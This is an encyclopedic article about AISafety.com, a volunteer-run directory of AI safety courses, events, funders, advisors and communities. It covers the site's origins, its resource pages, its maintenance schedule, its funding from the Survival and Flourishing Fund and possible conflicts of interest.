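# AISafety.com, the directory of AI safety courses, events, funders and communities

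## What AISafety.com is and the projects it grew from

AISafety.com is a free website that lists resources for getting into the field of AI safety. Visitors can look up self-study courses, events, training programs, local groups, funders, jobs and advisors, or browse a map of the field's organizations. It mostly serves newcomers, though people already in the field also use it, for instance to find a group in a city they are visiting. A few core members and many volunteers run it. They built it because people kept failing to find the useful lists that already existed. Alignment Ecosystem Development, the volunteer group behind much of the site, wrote in *AISafety.com Fundraiser* that it often heard how hard such resources were to find and keep track of. Another problem was that lists of courses, funders and local groups generally go out of date, as Bryce Robertson, who leads the group, has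 pointed out. People outside the team had the same difficulty. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, a post on the EA Forum, opens with its author's experience of a field with seemingly countless organizations and many kinds of work.

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI, though people define its scope differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research, limits the term to technical work against "large unintended negative effects on the world". AISafety.com covers more kinds of work but concentrates on one kind of harm. A preview build of its homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, includes the phrase "focused on preventing human extinction from AI", and the fundraiser refers to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future.

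Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, is work that helps a research field grow, as opposed to the research itself. Manifund, a funding platform, describes a call for proposals that lists training programs, events, groups, coworking spaces, media, online infrastructure and career advising under that heading. A directory such as AISafety.com is a form of online infrastructure. The team announces changes to the site on two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong belongs to the rationalist community, which is interested in how people can reason and decide better. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. AI safety is a major topic in both communities, and most of the site's early history survives as posts and comments on the two forums.

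### A domain, a reading group and a startup

Søren Elverlin, then a software developer in Denmark, owned the domain long before it held a directory. *About us*, the site's team page, says he founded the group AI Safety Danmark in 2016 and bought AISafety.com in 2017. The only source for both dates is a preview build of the site, which still had placeholder Latin in place of a team member's biography. Invitations to Elverlin's reading group are consistent with the dates. An early one on LessWrong, *AI Safety Reading Group*, announced a meeting on Wednesday the 1st of February, so it must be from 2017, and linked to a list of past articles on a different site, airca.dk. By the time of a later invitation with the same title, the list had moved to aisafety.com/reading-group.

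The format has hardly changed since. According to *AISafety.com Reading Group*, meetings start with small talk and introductions, then the host summarizes an article for about 20 minutes. The group discusses it and chooses the next week's reading, and the summary is later posted on YouTube. Guests have included well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano, Eric Drexler, Robin Hanson and Rohin Shah. The group met every other week for a while, but by *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* it was meeting every Thursday again, in a virtual coworking space, to discuss a chapter of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

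The startup came out of this group. In early 2021 Elverlin began to think that advanced AI might arrive sooner than he had assumed, and he prepared to leave his job. Elverlin (2023) describes what followed in *Retrospective*, a LessWrong post of 12 May 2023. The group had read an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that argued for studying alignment (how to get AI systems to do what people intend) on models that are already useful, and this led to an idea for a business. Elverlin, Volkan Erdogan, Timothy Aris and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, planned to use GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to automate business processes for companies in exchange for data for alignment research. Elverlin put in 420,000 Danish kroner, about $55,000, and drew no salary.

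He wanted to use the data to study the limits of language models. GPT-3 seemed able to sort the emails in a shared mailbox, but it failed where a person would break the routine for a good reason. For example, if a customer asks whether a product can arrive before a certain date and the answer is just barely no, a human operator who sees a large profit in the order will bend the procedure. The team could not get GPT-3 to do so. Elverlin suspected that such failures came from a general inability of language models to reason strategically, which, if so, would affect when such models become dangerous.

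Elverlin found one client, a large company that wanted to stay anonymous. It paid $1,300 a month for a tool that checked Word documents. The client liked the tool, but it produced none of the data. He never sold the full project, in which several fine-tuned GPT-3 models would act on incoming emails. By his account, the client's own automation department started a competing project, and the person in charge of the purchase stalled for a month until Elverlin concluded, correctly, that the company would choose its own. Meanwhile, Microsoft was preparing to put language models into Office. Then GPT-4 came out, and his experiments with it indicated that the failures he had been studying were ordinary weaknesses of GPT-3. He stopped in mid-April 2023, after 18 months.

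The last of these three obstacles did the most damage to the original purpose, since even a paying client would have left the company with little worth studying. Elverlin had also kept the company as quiet as he could because he did not want to speed up AI capabilities, and that hurt both fundraising and sales. In November 2021 he gave the venture a 20% chance of success, and the application that won it $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism community, put the chance of failure at 60%. He wrote that the company, AISafety.com A/S, would probably "undergo a substantial pivot", but did not say to what.

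### The lists that volunteers had already built

Most of the directory's contents came from earlier projects. Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a volunteer-based group, had been building small websites for the field, usually with one list per domain, such as aisafety.training, aisafety.community and aisafety.world. It also kept a list of spare domains, at ea.domains, for projects nobody had started yet. An independent organizer who goes only by the name plex funded much of this from savings, and later counted the map, the list of funders and the newsletter among the results of "quite a few years" of self-funded work.

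The training list began at AI Safety Support, an Australian charity that helped people who wanted to enter the field. Its staff kept an internal document of programs, conferences and other events for use in free career coaching calls. They made it public in *Announcing aisafety.training*, with a view of application deadlines, a timeline and a table. Anyone could add an entry through a form or send a correction by email. The charity also asked for volunteers to spend a few hours every week checking the places where organizers announce programs and events. In a fundraising appeal, Alignment Ecosystem Development (2024) says it built the front end and continued to maintain the site.

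AI Safety Support closed in July 2023, according to its EA Forum entry. JJ Hepburn, who ran the charity, announced an indefinite pause in *Shutting down AI Safety Support* and confirmed in the comments that he was burnt out and that the money had run out. He had been waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, and learned only afterwards that the fund was short of money too. The list stayed online after the charity closed. A public scan of *aisafety.training* from 1 January, evidently in 2024, still shows the timeline and the table. Below them is a section on self-study with courses, reading lists and advice to form a study group, since courses with a facilitator had far more applicants than places.

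aisafety.events was a younger sister site, for finding events both online and in person. AED described it in the 2024 appeal as a close partner project that had not yet launched. By that May it had at least a newsletter.

The best-known of the predecessors was the map at aisafety.world, which launched in 2023. Hamish drew the field as an illustrated landscape of research organizations, blogs and forums, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career support and funders. Readers could hover over an item for a short description or click through to its website. plex started the project, and Nonlinear paid for it with a bounty. The entries came from a spreadsheet, and readers could suggest changes by commenting on the sheet, through a form or on Discord. When the map launched, someone asked how it would find resources in future, and Hamish knew of no plans beyond the bounty. AED took on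 the upkeep. A scan of *aisafety.world* from 19 April 2024 shows that the map had been updated eleven days earlier and had roughly 200 labels, ranging from OpenAI and Anthropic to the blogs of single researchers and already including AISafety.com.

AED's volunteers chose their most open method for the list of communities. They put it at aisafety.community as a shared document in which anyone with an account could add a group or rewrite a description. The editing permissions were wrong at first, so the first people who tried to help could not change anything. After the permissions were fixed, strangers began adding entries. plex later reported 49 online communities, a new section with 12 student groups, and a form for people who would rather not edit the document. At a reader's request, the volunteers also added a column that separated online groups from those that meet in person.

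AED kept a table of projects that needed volunteers, which EA Opportunity Board's *Help Improve the AI Alignment Ecosystem by Supporting these Projects* advertised to a wider audience. At the same time, a volunteer had taken over a separate database of quick projects for effective altruists and filled it from the sources he had on hand, mostly posts of ideas for AI safety. He planned to merge its data with AED's. One commenter warned him that people in effective altruism often start lists because they assume others will want them, but few people end up using them, and advised him to track whether anyone actually did a project. The list of funders, which is less well documented, grew out of the Future Funding List, another AED project.

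### The mergers of May 2024

Before there was a single site for AI safety resources, a reader commented on the announcement of aisafety.training that they looked forward to one website replacing a whole folder of AI safety bookmarks. The reply was that someone was working on it. In its 2024 appeal, AED wrote that AISafety.com was "being rebuilt" to become the central hub for the field. Elverlin had a suitable domain that was no longer needed for a startup, and AED had the lists to put on it.

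The events projects were combined first. On 3 May 2024 the team announced that it had merged the newsletters of aisafety.training and aisafety.events into one weekly email covering new events, new training programs, date changes and open calls. It had also merged the two listings on a page at aisafety.com/events-and-training.

Two weeks later, on 17 May, the full directory followed. Elverlin, plex and colleagues (2024), in *AISafety.com*, introduced it as a "list-of-lists" that community members would maintain. The other two signatories were Robertson, who looked after the listings and quality control, and Melissa Samworth, who designed the site. They credited a lead developer and 18 volunteers by name or pseudonym, and Elverlin paid the costs out of his own pocket. Their credits also make clear how much of the launch was assembly:

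| Part of the site at launch | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Map | aisafety.world |
| Communities | aisafety.community |
| Events and training programs | aisafety.training and aisafety.events |
| Volunteer projects | AED's projects list |
| Funders | Future Funding List, under AED's care |
| Jobs | Job board of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit |
| Introductory video | 80,000 Hours' own introduction, with its permission |
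| Reading guide | AISafety.info, an interactive FAQ that Robert Miles leads |

AED compiled all of these except the last three. The jobs page takes its entries from 80,000 Hours' database, so another organization does most of the updating. The reading guide, by the developer Peter Hozák, sat on the page as an embedded piece of AISafety.info. That remains a separate site, which answers questions about AI risk, while AISafety.com points people to things they can join or apply to.

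The lists' contents moved to AISafety.com, but no later record settles whether any of the four old domains now redirects there. The two scans show aisafety.training and aisafety.world still working under their own names in the months before the launch. In April 2025 the team replaced Hamish's map with a new one at AISafety.com/map, which it announced in *Map of AI Safety v2*, and in 2026 it split the merged events page in two, as *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* explains. In a later profile, Alignment Ecosystem Development lists AISafety.com among its key projects and no longer mentions aisafety.training, aisafety.community or aisafety.world. Robertson wrote that the team maintains the AI safety part of the database of quick projects at AISafety.com/projects, but that as far as he knew, nobody was maintaining the rest.

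## What each page lists

Most of AISafety.com's resource pages are lists. The team last counted 11 pages in April 2026, when it announced a page for founders in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*. It has since split the page for events and training programs in two, which makes 12. A typical listing has a name, a description of one or two sentences and a few labels that visitors can filter by.

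| Page | Launched | Labels or other details |
|---|---|---|
| Self-study | May 2024 | Category, creator |
| Communities | May 2024 | Platform, activity level, focus |
| Events | May 2024, separate page since 2026 | Entry bar, cost and more |
| Training programs | May 2024, separate page since 2026 | Entry bar, cost or stipend and more |
| Funding | May 2024 | Type, whether applications are open |
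| Jobs | May 2024 | Entries come from 80,000 Hours |
| Volunteer projects | May 2024 | Contact, status |
| Map | May 2024, new version April 2025 | Category |
| Donation guide | 2024 | A guide, not a list |
| Advisors | January 2025 | Focus, status |
| Media channels | March 2025 | Format |
| Founder toolkit | April 2026 | Type |

The labels, examples and counts in this section come mainly from March 2026 preview builds (test versions of the site), so the live pages may differ in some details.

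### Courses, reading lists and media

The self-study page lists material people can work through alone. A preview of *Self-study* has 24 entries, ranging from a 75-minute Google DeepMind course with recorded talks and exercises to a graduate course at Harvard. Some entries, such as a course for economists and a math-heavy reading list by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy, are for narrow audiences.

Each of the 24 entries has at least one of four categories: introductory, technical alignment, governance or strategy. Fifteen are in technical alignment, seven are introductory and four are in governance. One of the governance entries is *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook that also covers the technical side.

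That preview has no date, but BAISH, a local group in Buenos Aires, has republished part of the list. Its *Learning Resources*, updated on 22 October 2025, has the same introduction and at least one identical entry, so the entries are unlikely to be placeholders. The 11 pages the team counted do not include the reading guide that came with the 2024 launch, and the new homepage sends people with basic questions to AISafety.info instead.

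The media channels page, which opened in March 2025 as Stay Informed, is more selective. It lists the team's top recommendations in eight formats: articles, blogs, books, forums, newsletters, podcasts, Twitter/X accounts and YouTube channels. Visitors can filter by format. The team thought the page would be especially handy for organizers when newcomers ask them for a good book or podcast.

### Communities and advisors

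The communities page lists online and in-person groups. Since the 2024 launch, the team has added an interactive map of the in-person groups, of which there were already more than 100. Below the map is a searchable list of all groups. In the preview of *Communities* dated 30 March 2026, the platform label shows whether a group meets locally or on a service such as Discord, Slack or Telegram, and another label shows whether it focuses mainly on AI safety or only touches on it.

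The bar for inclusion is low. The entries include AI Safety Tokyo, which holds a monthly study group, Monoid, which has a space in Moscow for discussing mathematics and AI safety, and a Russian-language chat for readers of the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, where AI safety sometimes comes up. At least 17 student groups are listed despite having no website, including groups in Nigeria, India, Ecuador and Vietnam. The directory may be one of the few places where students at those universities can find out that the group exists.

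Groups that stop meeting stay on the list with the label "inactive". AI Safety Uppsala, for example, became inactive because its original organizer no longer had time, according to its entry. These entries can save a visitor from trying to join a group that no longer meets, or show a would-be organizer where one used to be.

The advisors page lists people and organizations that offer free calls. *14+ AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to* (Robertson and Elverlin, 2025) announced it on 21 January 2025. Robertson wrote that a call with 80,000 Hours was largely why he ended up in his role. According to the EA Forum version, *14 AI Safety Advisors You Can Speak to*, the team also expected people already in the field to send newcomers to the page. The team invited others to offer calls by setting up a booking calendar.

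By 16 March 2026 the preview of *Advisors* had 22 entries, three of them inactive. Most advisors help people decide how to contribute, often serving a particular group such as civil servants, consultants or students choosing a thesis topic. Four have the label "other", including one that helps researchers with grants and tax and another that explains the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Elverlin lists himself as an advisor for people with unusual backgrounds or skills.

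### Events and training programs

For a long time, the page for events and training programs consisted of tables embedded from Airtable, an online database service. The team found this page limited and not very user-friendly. In 2026 it built two separate pages with their own design, as *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* describes, and began listing the entry bar and the cost or stipend. It also added a permanent list of recurring training programs, which users had long requested, so that people who have just missed a deadline can find programs that are likely to run again.

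The split probably happened in the summer. The 12 June newsletter still linked to the old combined page, and the announcement of the split invited readers to a September event whose applications closed on 14 August.

The weekly newsletter, *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), covers only new announcements. Each item has dates, a place, a short description and, where there is one, an application deadline. The number of items varies a lot, as four consecutive issues show:

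| Issue | New events | New training programs |
|---|---:|---:|
| 21 May 2026 | 5 | 3 |
| 29 May 2026 | 8 | 0 |
| 5 June 2026 | 5 | 12 |
| 12 June 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 17 |

Nine of the 12 programs in the 5 June issue came from two organizers. Iliad, which runs courses and fellowships in the mathematics of alignment, had five, and ML4Good, which runs eight-day bootcamps, had four. Of the 21 events, nine were online and the rest were in cities from Toronto to Seoul. Six were general effective altruism conferences, where AI safety is one topic among several. Others were more specific, such as a contest with a $50,000 prize pool to build lie detectors for language models. The 12 June issue listed a protest at the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

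MATS, a fellowship that pairs researchers with mentors, appears in several parts of the site. The 21 May newsletter announced its autumn 2026 round, with ten weeks of research in Berkeley or London, a possible funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and a deadline of 7 June. It didn't mention the $5,000 monthly stipend, the $8,000 monthly compute budget, or the housing, meals and travel that MATS was also offering, although many applicants would want to know about them. The new training page has a place to list the stipend.

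The map has a general entry for MATS that does not change with every round. In the March preview, the entry describes 12 weeks of research in Berkeley, with no mention of London. It may have been right for earlier rounds, since this was the first autumn one, but anyone relying on the map alone would have had the wrong length and only one of the two cities. For people who do not get in, the self-study page lists the curriculum that MATS uses for its discussions of AI safety strategy.

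### Funders, founders and donors

The funding page sorts its entries into six types: funds, grant programs, grant-based fellowships, platforms, incubators (programs that help people start organizations) and venture capitalists. Visitors can also filter by the type of recipient and by whether a funder is taking applications. The preview of *Funding* from 19 March 2026 has 61 entries, of which 26 were taking applications, nearly all on a rolling basis. The entries range from grants of a few thousand dollars for journalists to a Schmidt Sciences program with grants of up to $5 million for technical research.

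Most of the other 35 were closed, and some had been inactive for years. Lightspeed Grants, for instance, gave out $8 million in 2023 and has done nothing since. Applicants can filter out the closed ones, but the full list makes the field look better funded than it is at any given time.

People who run AI safety projects told the team that keeping track of funders and their application windows was a pain, so the team started a second newsletter. *New AI Safety Funding newsletter* announced it when the site had ten resource pages. The newsletter draws on the funding page's database and covers new opportunities and those about to close. The team planned to send it about twice a month.

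One reader asked the team to add the share of applications that each funder had approved in the past year. They argued that many people considering becoming researchers worry about getting funded, and that even one number per funder, updated once a year, would help a great deal. The team recorded the idea but wondered whether people might be discouraged if the rates were lower than they expected. The reader answered that they had met many people, often software engineers with financial responsibilities, who did not feel safe becoming researchers without some idea of their chances of getting funded. They could not think of anyone who had been overconfident about getting funding, but said their sample might not be representative.

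The reader's argument is stronger. If low acceptance rates put some people off, those people may otherwise have given up a salary on a false assumption. Still, one figure per funder could mislead, since a fund's overall rate may be a poor guide to a strong applicant's chances. The March 2026 preview has no acceptance rates.

The founder toolkit is the newest resource page. The team built it because they think the field has too few organizations. It was largely the suggestion of Ryan Kidd of MATS, who kept sending the same resources to potential founders. A preview of *Founder Toolkit* from 24 March 2026, shortly before the launch, has 28 entries: ten venture capitalists, eight incubators, seven fiscal sponsors and three articles or tools. A fiscal sponsor takes in money and handles administration for a project without its own legal entity.

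All the venture capitalists and incubators in the toolkit were already on the funding page, so the new material is mostly fiscal sponsors and tools, one of which drafts a theory of change from a founder's documents. The team had anticipated this overlap when a reader proposed a page on entrepreneurship. It replied that some of the suggested resources would fit better on existing pages, and added several to the list of funders. The toolkit also lacks the funding page's label for open applications, so a founder has to go back to that page to see which incubators are accepting people.

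The donation guide has advice for people who want to give money to the field, based on how much money and time they have. Among other options, it lists giving to a fund such as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. A reader who liked the guide's simplicity said he had at first mistaken the link to that fund for ordinary text. The team explained that its links had become harder to notice after it brightened the surrounding text.

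### Jobs and volunteer projects

The jobs page is still a filtered part of the 80,000 Hours job board and updates automatically. The openings include research, policy and operations.

The volunteer page lists unpaid work, mostly on websites and other tools for the field. A preview of *Volunteer projects* from 24 March 2026 had 34 entries, each with a contact and a status. Seventeen were active, three had paused, and 14 needed an owner, usually because nobody had taken on the idea yet. The contact for ten of those 14 was either Robertson or the Center for Existential Safety. The ideas include translations of key documents for readers in Germany, France, Japan and Korea, and a website that ranks the most likely ways for a person living today to die. In its own entry, AISafety.com asks for help with user research, promotion and development.

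The statuses are not always reliable. GiveWiki, a site for evaluating charities, appears as an active project seeking volunteers, but the preview of the funding page from five days earlier describes it as no longer active.

### The map

The map gives an overview of the whole field, whereas the other pages help visitors with one task each. Users had found Hamish's original useful but in need of better organization, usability and design. The 2025 version is also a drawn landscape, with an area for each of 16 categories:

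- **Research and policy:** conceptual research, empirical research, capabilities research, forecasting, strategy, governance and advocacy
- **Help for people and projects:** career support, funding, research support, training and education, and general resources
- **Media:** blogs, newsletters, podcasts and videos

Below the landscape, the same data appears as a searchable list of cards, which is easier to use for someone who already knows what they want. Each card has a short description and can belong to several categories. The Future of Life Institute, for example, is listed under advocacy, governance and funding. The preview of 25 March 2026 has just over 300 cards, compared with roughly 200 labels on the old map two years earlier. Training and education is the most common first category, with about 40 cards.

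Discontinued projects have their own area, which the team calls a graveyard. The team kept them because it thought people would value seeing what had already existed. The list of cards also includes some dormant blogs, such as alignment researcher Paul Christiano's, which is listed as no longer active but having a high-quality archive.

The map lists organizations without endorsing them. Capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, has its own category, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. The first three are also listed under empirical research for their safety work. According to OpenAI's card, roughly half of its AI safety researchers left during 2024. The advocacy area includes groups that want to stop these companies, such as PauseAI, which organizes protests for a pause in AI development, and Stop AI, which uses non-violent civil resistance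 to seek a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans. Newcomers can therefore find groups on both sides of a major dispute within the field, though the short descriptions do little to explain it.

The map also includes AISafety.com itself, five of its resource pages and both of its newsletters. When the team released the new version, it was considering adding a button to recenter the view and a link to the underlying data. It also wanted to print large copies, and had asked Lighthaven, an event space in Berkeley, whether it would like one.

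### The homepage

The growing number of pages made it harder to find the right one. Soon after the 2024 launch, a reader of the announcement by Elverlin and colleagues asked for the menu to be at the top of the homepage, to avoid scrolling down to it. The team redesigned the homepage in 2025, after user research found that many regular visitors knew only one or two of the ten pages. The team said the old site had basically thrown a bunch of resources at people. In *New homepage for AI safety resources*, it said it hoped to make the pages easier to discover by putting them more clearly in the top navigation.

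The new design is organized around what a visitor might want to do. In a preview of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, the blocks have titles such as "Join a community", "Get funding" and "Speak to an advisor". Several blocks recommend one option and link to the full list. The preview suggests the AI Alignment Slack, a large chat group, for people who want to join a community, introductory courses from the training organization BlueDot Impact for people who want to learn, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for medium to large projects that need funding. This spares newcomers from comparing dozens of entries but gives the team's choices a good deal of influence. The team was also considering a chatbot that would suggest resources based on a person's goals, skills and location.

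The volunteer weekend that the team planned for 17–20 September 2026 in Blackpool, England, may have led to more changes. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* invited designers, developers, project managers and people who could promote the site, and offered free accommodation and meals. Participants were to choose their projects on the first day, and there is no known public report of what they built.

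## Who runs the site and how listings are kept current

The core team has four people. A preview of *About us* lists Søren Elverlin as project lead, also working on the back end, Bryce Robertson as project manager, Melissa Samworth on product design and the front end, and plex as founder and advisor. Robertson ran a video agency but closed it after GPT-4 came out in 2023 to work on AI safety full time. Only plex's biography is still placeholder text, so it is unclear what plex founded, though it was probably AED or its lists, since Elverlin owned the domain.

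The roles have shifted since the launch. The 2024 credits by Elverlin and colleagues list Elverlin as owner and funder, a developer called nemo as the back-end lead, and plex as one of the volunteers. The site now has more than 30 volunteers, who usually join for one project at a time, in development, design or user research. Volunteer John Litborn co-signed the announcement of the founder toolkit, and volunteer Emily Marais co-signed the one for the new events and training pages.

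AISafety.com overlaps with Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED) but is distinct from it. Elverlin leads the site and Robertson leads AED. AED supplied most of the lists for the site's launch and receives the grant that pays for the work. It now counts the site among its key projects, along with AISafety.info. The team calls AISafety.com a community project, and no known document sets out who has the final say.

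### Funding

In 2024 Elverlin paid the costs himself, and the team did not accept donations. It asked people to report problems or volunteer instead. AED has since opened a page on the donation platform Every.org, and that page lists one donor. A separate donation page for AISafety.com lists none and repeats the same appeal three times, so the team may never have finished it.

The site's main funder is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to *About us*, SFF provides about $100,000 a year, which covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and costs such as hosting. The team counts the two paid members as 1.25 employees, so the part-time job is about a quarter of a full-time one. *About us* doesn't name them, but Robertson is presumably the full-time employee.

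The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $91,000 for general support of AED. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an investor who decides how to divide it with the help of evaluators called recommenders. Each recommender estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant, then revises the estimates after discussion with the others. Tallinn sets how much to defer to each recommender, software simulates how the money would then be divided, and he can adjust the final amounts. Six recommenders on the main track accounted for $86,000 of AED's total, and three on a track concerned with freedom accounted for the other $5,000. AED had already been awarded $10,000 of the total as an advance. The $91,000 was about 0.3% of the round's $34.33 million.

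The grant does not exactly match the team's figure because it is for AED as a whole, which also maintains AISafety.info. That site received its own $47,000 recommendation in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) but is not listed separately in 2025, so the $91,000 may have to cover both. The records also confirm only one year of funding. AED is not on the 2024 list, though SFF cautions that the list might be incomplete. SFF planned to announce its 2026 recommendations throughout the fall, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants. There is no known result for AED yet.

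The money reaches AED through Ashgro, a fiscal sponsor.

### How a listing enters, changes and leaves

Robertson finds many entries by reading the EA Forum and LessWrong. When someone announces a new project there, he often replies that he has added it. From the EA Forum, he added an AI policy course called Deep Dive, a conference in Mexico City, and Trajectory Labs, an AI safety office in Toronto. From LessWrong, he added the group Aether to the map and the communities page, and a security bootcamp to the events page and the newsletter.

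People can also suggest entries through the "Suggest listing" button on each resource page, and funders can add themselves to the funding page. The forum user agucova, who had volunteered on the 2024 launch, supplied some of the local groups for the interactive map of communities.

The team does not seem to have published any inclusion criteria, so an organization it turns down would have no stated standard to appeal to. The closest thing is the description at the top of each page. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes the map as covering the "key organizations, programs, and projects" in the field but does not define "key". The media channels page lists the team's top recommendations. When a reader suggested more, Robertson added some without explaining the choice.

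People submit corrections in much the same ways, through a "Suggest a correction" button, an anonymous feedback form, or a comment on a forum. After a career advising service announced its relaunch, Robertson updated its status on the advisors page. Another time, a reader noticed that an organization was missing from the map. It was already on the funding page, but nobody had copied it over. A correction made on one page can also fail to be copied to another, which would explain how GiveWiki could be listed as inactive on one page and as looking for volunteers on another.

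Few entries seem to be removed completely. In summer 2025, Robertson replied to a post about EU funding of up to €9.08 million for AI safety organizations and said he had added it to the funders page. The March 2026 preview of *Funding* still lists what is evidently the same opportunity, now described in the past tense and closed to applications. The Nonlinear Network, which presented applications to a circle of donors, is also still listed, with a note that its last round was in 2024. Past events presumably drop off the list of upcoming ones. There is no known rule for when the team deletes anything else.

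### The maintenance schedule

Until early 2025 the team mostly updated listings as it heard of changes. Robertson then published a schedule of regular checks so that nothing would be missed. The schedule includes the advisors page, which opened on 21 January 2025, but not the media channels page, which opened in March, so it was probably written between those dates. The last column below is calculated from the intervals between checks, assuming that the team keeps to the schedule and that every check catches every error.

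| Page | Scheduled checks | Longest an error should last |
|---|---|---|
| Events and training programs | New entries twice a week; dates and deadlines every 2 weeks | About 4 days for a missing entry, 2 weeks for a changed deadline |
| Funding | Open or closed status every 2 weeks; full sweep every 3 months | 2 weeks for status, 3 months for the rest |
| Map | Links every month; full sweep every 3 months | 1 month for a broken link, 3 months for the rest |
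| Self-study | Full sweep every 3 months | 3 months |
| Communities | Full sweep every 3 months; possibly a request to organizers every 6 months | 3 months |
| Volunteer projects | Full sweep every 3 months; request to owners of active projects every 6 months | 3 months, or 6 if only the owner knows |
| Advisors | Full sweep every 3 months | 3 months |
| Donation guide | Links every 3 months; full review every 6 months | 3 months for a broken link, 6 months for the rest |
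| Jobs | Automatic updates from 80,000 Hours | Depends on 80,000 Hours |
| Media channels, founder toolkit | Opened after the schedule | Unknown |

If a funder closes the day after the team checks it, the page can list it as open for almost two weeks. A course that shuts down the day after a check can stay listed for almost three months unless someone reports it. If changes happen at random times, the average delay is half the maximum, about one week for funders and six weeks for courses.

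For funders, wrongly marking an open one as closed is worse than wrongly marking a closed one as open. An applicant who finds that a funder listed as open has closed loses a little time, but one who filters for open funders will never see a funder wrongly marked as closed. A call that lasts less than two weeks could open and close between checks. Closing dates help, but in the March 2026 preview only two of the open funders had one, so visitors depend on the team noticing when any of the others stops taking applications.

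The scheduled checks can miss some errors. A link check will not catch an organization that has stopped working but left its website up. Student groups without a website are even harder to check, since the team may have to ask the organizers whether a group still meets, and this is the only check marked "maybe" in the schedule.

The workload looks manageable. Checking the status of 61 funders every two weeks comes to about 1,600 checks a year, and checking the map's roughly 300 cards every three months adds 1,200. At three minutes each, that would be about 140 hours a year. Robertson described the schedule as a minimum, since the team also updates listings as soon as it learns of changes.

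### The "last updated" dates

The schedule led to a small redesign. Each page already had a "last updated" date, but it was in an unusual place, and one reader noticed it only when they were about to suggest adding one. They recommended putting it below the page title so that visitors would know the lists were current. Robertson did this on every resource page.

In the March 2026 previews, the dates appear under the titles and range from 7 March, in one build of the map, to 30 March for communities. They are not simply build dates, because the funding page and the *Founder Toolkit* come from the same build but have dates five days apart. They are still a poor test of whether the schedule is followed, because a date may change when someone edits a single entry and does not show whether anyone checked the others.

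The update labels on the preview homepages don't show how current the listings are. One build of *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* features a conference in December 2025 and another features one in May 2026, but the map is labelled "Updated 5 days ago" in both, so the label is almost certainly a placeholder.

Checking properly whether the listings are kept current would require dated copies of the live pages over several months. The best public evidence so far is the events newsletter, whose four issues from 21 May to 12 June 2026 came out seven or eight days apart. The team was evidently looking for new events at least weekly, but the newsletter gives no evidence about the less frequent sweeps.

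### Independence from funders

SFF funds AISafety.com and is also one of the funders the site recommends. The funding block on the preview homepage features SFF more prominently than any other funder, with the label "Best for medium to large projects". There is no note beside it saying that SFF funds the site, so visitors would have to open *About us* to find out. Only previews of the homepage were available, so the live version may differ.

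The choice of SFF is defensible on its merits. Its recommendations in 2025 ranged from $15,950 to just over $2 million, and it accepts applications all year for its advance grants. The obvious alternative is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the funding page describes as the largest funder in existential risk reduction. But according to the same entry, Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, so it is less useful to someone looking for a place to apply. SFF also comes last in the preview of the full funding list, below several defunct funders, which suggests that the site is not trying to please a patron.

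The team addresses the issue in *About us*, under the heading "(Lack of) financial motivations". It says it works on the site because it cares about AI safety, and that its two paid members base their decisions only on what they think will have the most impact. It adds that this has proved "totally aligned with our funders' goals". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both salaries depend on SFF and, if the team and SFF have always agreed, nobody knows what would happen if they disagreed.

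The site has many other ties to its listings. Tallinn's fund, Metaplanet, is on the funding page and in the founder toolkit, as a venture capitalist. The toolkit also includes Ashgro, which handles AED's grant. In 2024, SFF recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an option in the donation guide. AED's own course is on the *Self-study* page, and its volunteer community is third in the preview of *In-person AI safety communities*.

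Most of these would belong in any thorough directory of such a small field, so their presence is weak evidence of bias. Favoritism would be more likely to show in what the site highlights or leaves out. There is no sign that SFF has asked for favoritism, and it recorded the grant's purpose only as general support. But the team has no known policy on conflicts of interest, and the homepage with the featured funder dates from 2025, the same year as the grant, so there is no earlier version to compare it with. A short disclosure next to SFF's name would help visitors judge the recommendation.

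## How people use the site and what is known about its effect

At AISafety.com's launch in 2024, Elverlin and colleagues asked readers how likely they were to use the site within a year and how likely they were to send it to someone. One person on LessWrong answered every question. They were "not super likely" to use it because they knew many of the resources first-hand, though they might visit to jump to a particular link. They put the chance of sending it to someone at 90%, because the lists suit so many kinds of people.

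The other reactions to the launch were friendly and mostly about details. Readers complained about grey text that was hard to read on a dim screen, and about an introductory video with flashing images and an abrupt ending. A broader suggestion was that the top of the homepage should tell newcomers who is behind the site and what they intend. On the EA Forum, someone asked whether anything similar existed for effective altruism as a whole, saying they had found courses and career advice scattered over many sites. Robertson knew of nothing as comprehensive and offered to share the map's code.

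After the November 2025 redesign, one commenter wrote that they now felt much more comfortable referring professionals to the site. Robertson asked what had held them back before, but nobody answered in the thread. Another commenter, who had already used the site extensively, called the new version a substantial improvement.

### Referrals and advice to newcomers

Other websites also send people to the lists. AISafety.info's *What training programs and courses are available for AI safety?* directs readers to AISafety.com for application dates and self-study courses. (This rests on a preview copy, so the live article may differ.) The article also has its own short list, which shows why the referral is useful. It describes MATS as four weeks of online study, a two-week research sprint and eight weeks in Berkeley, but MATS advertised a ten-week fellowship for autumn 2026. AED works on both sites,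 so the referral is hardly an outside endorsement.

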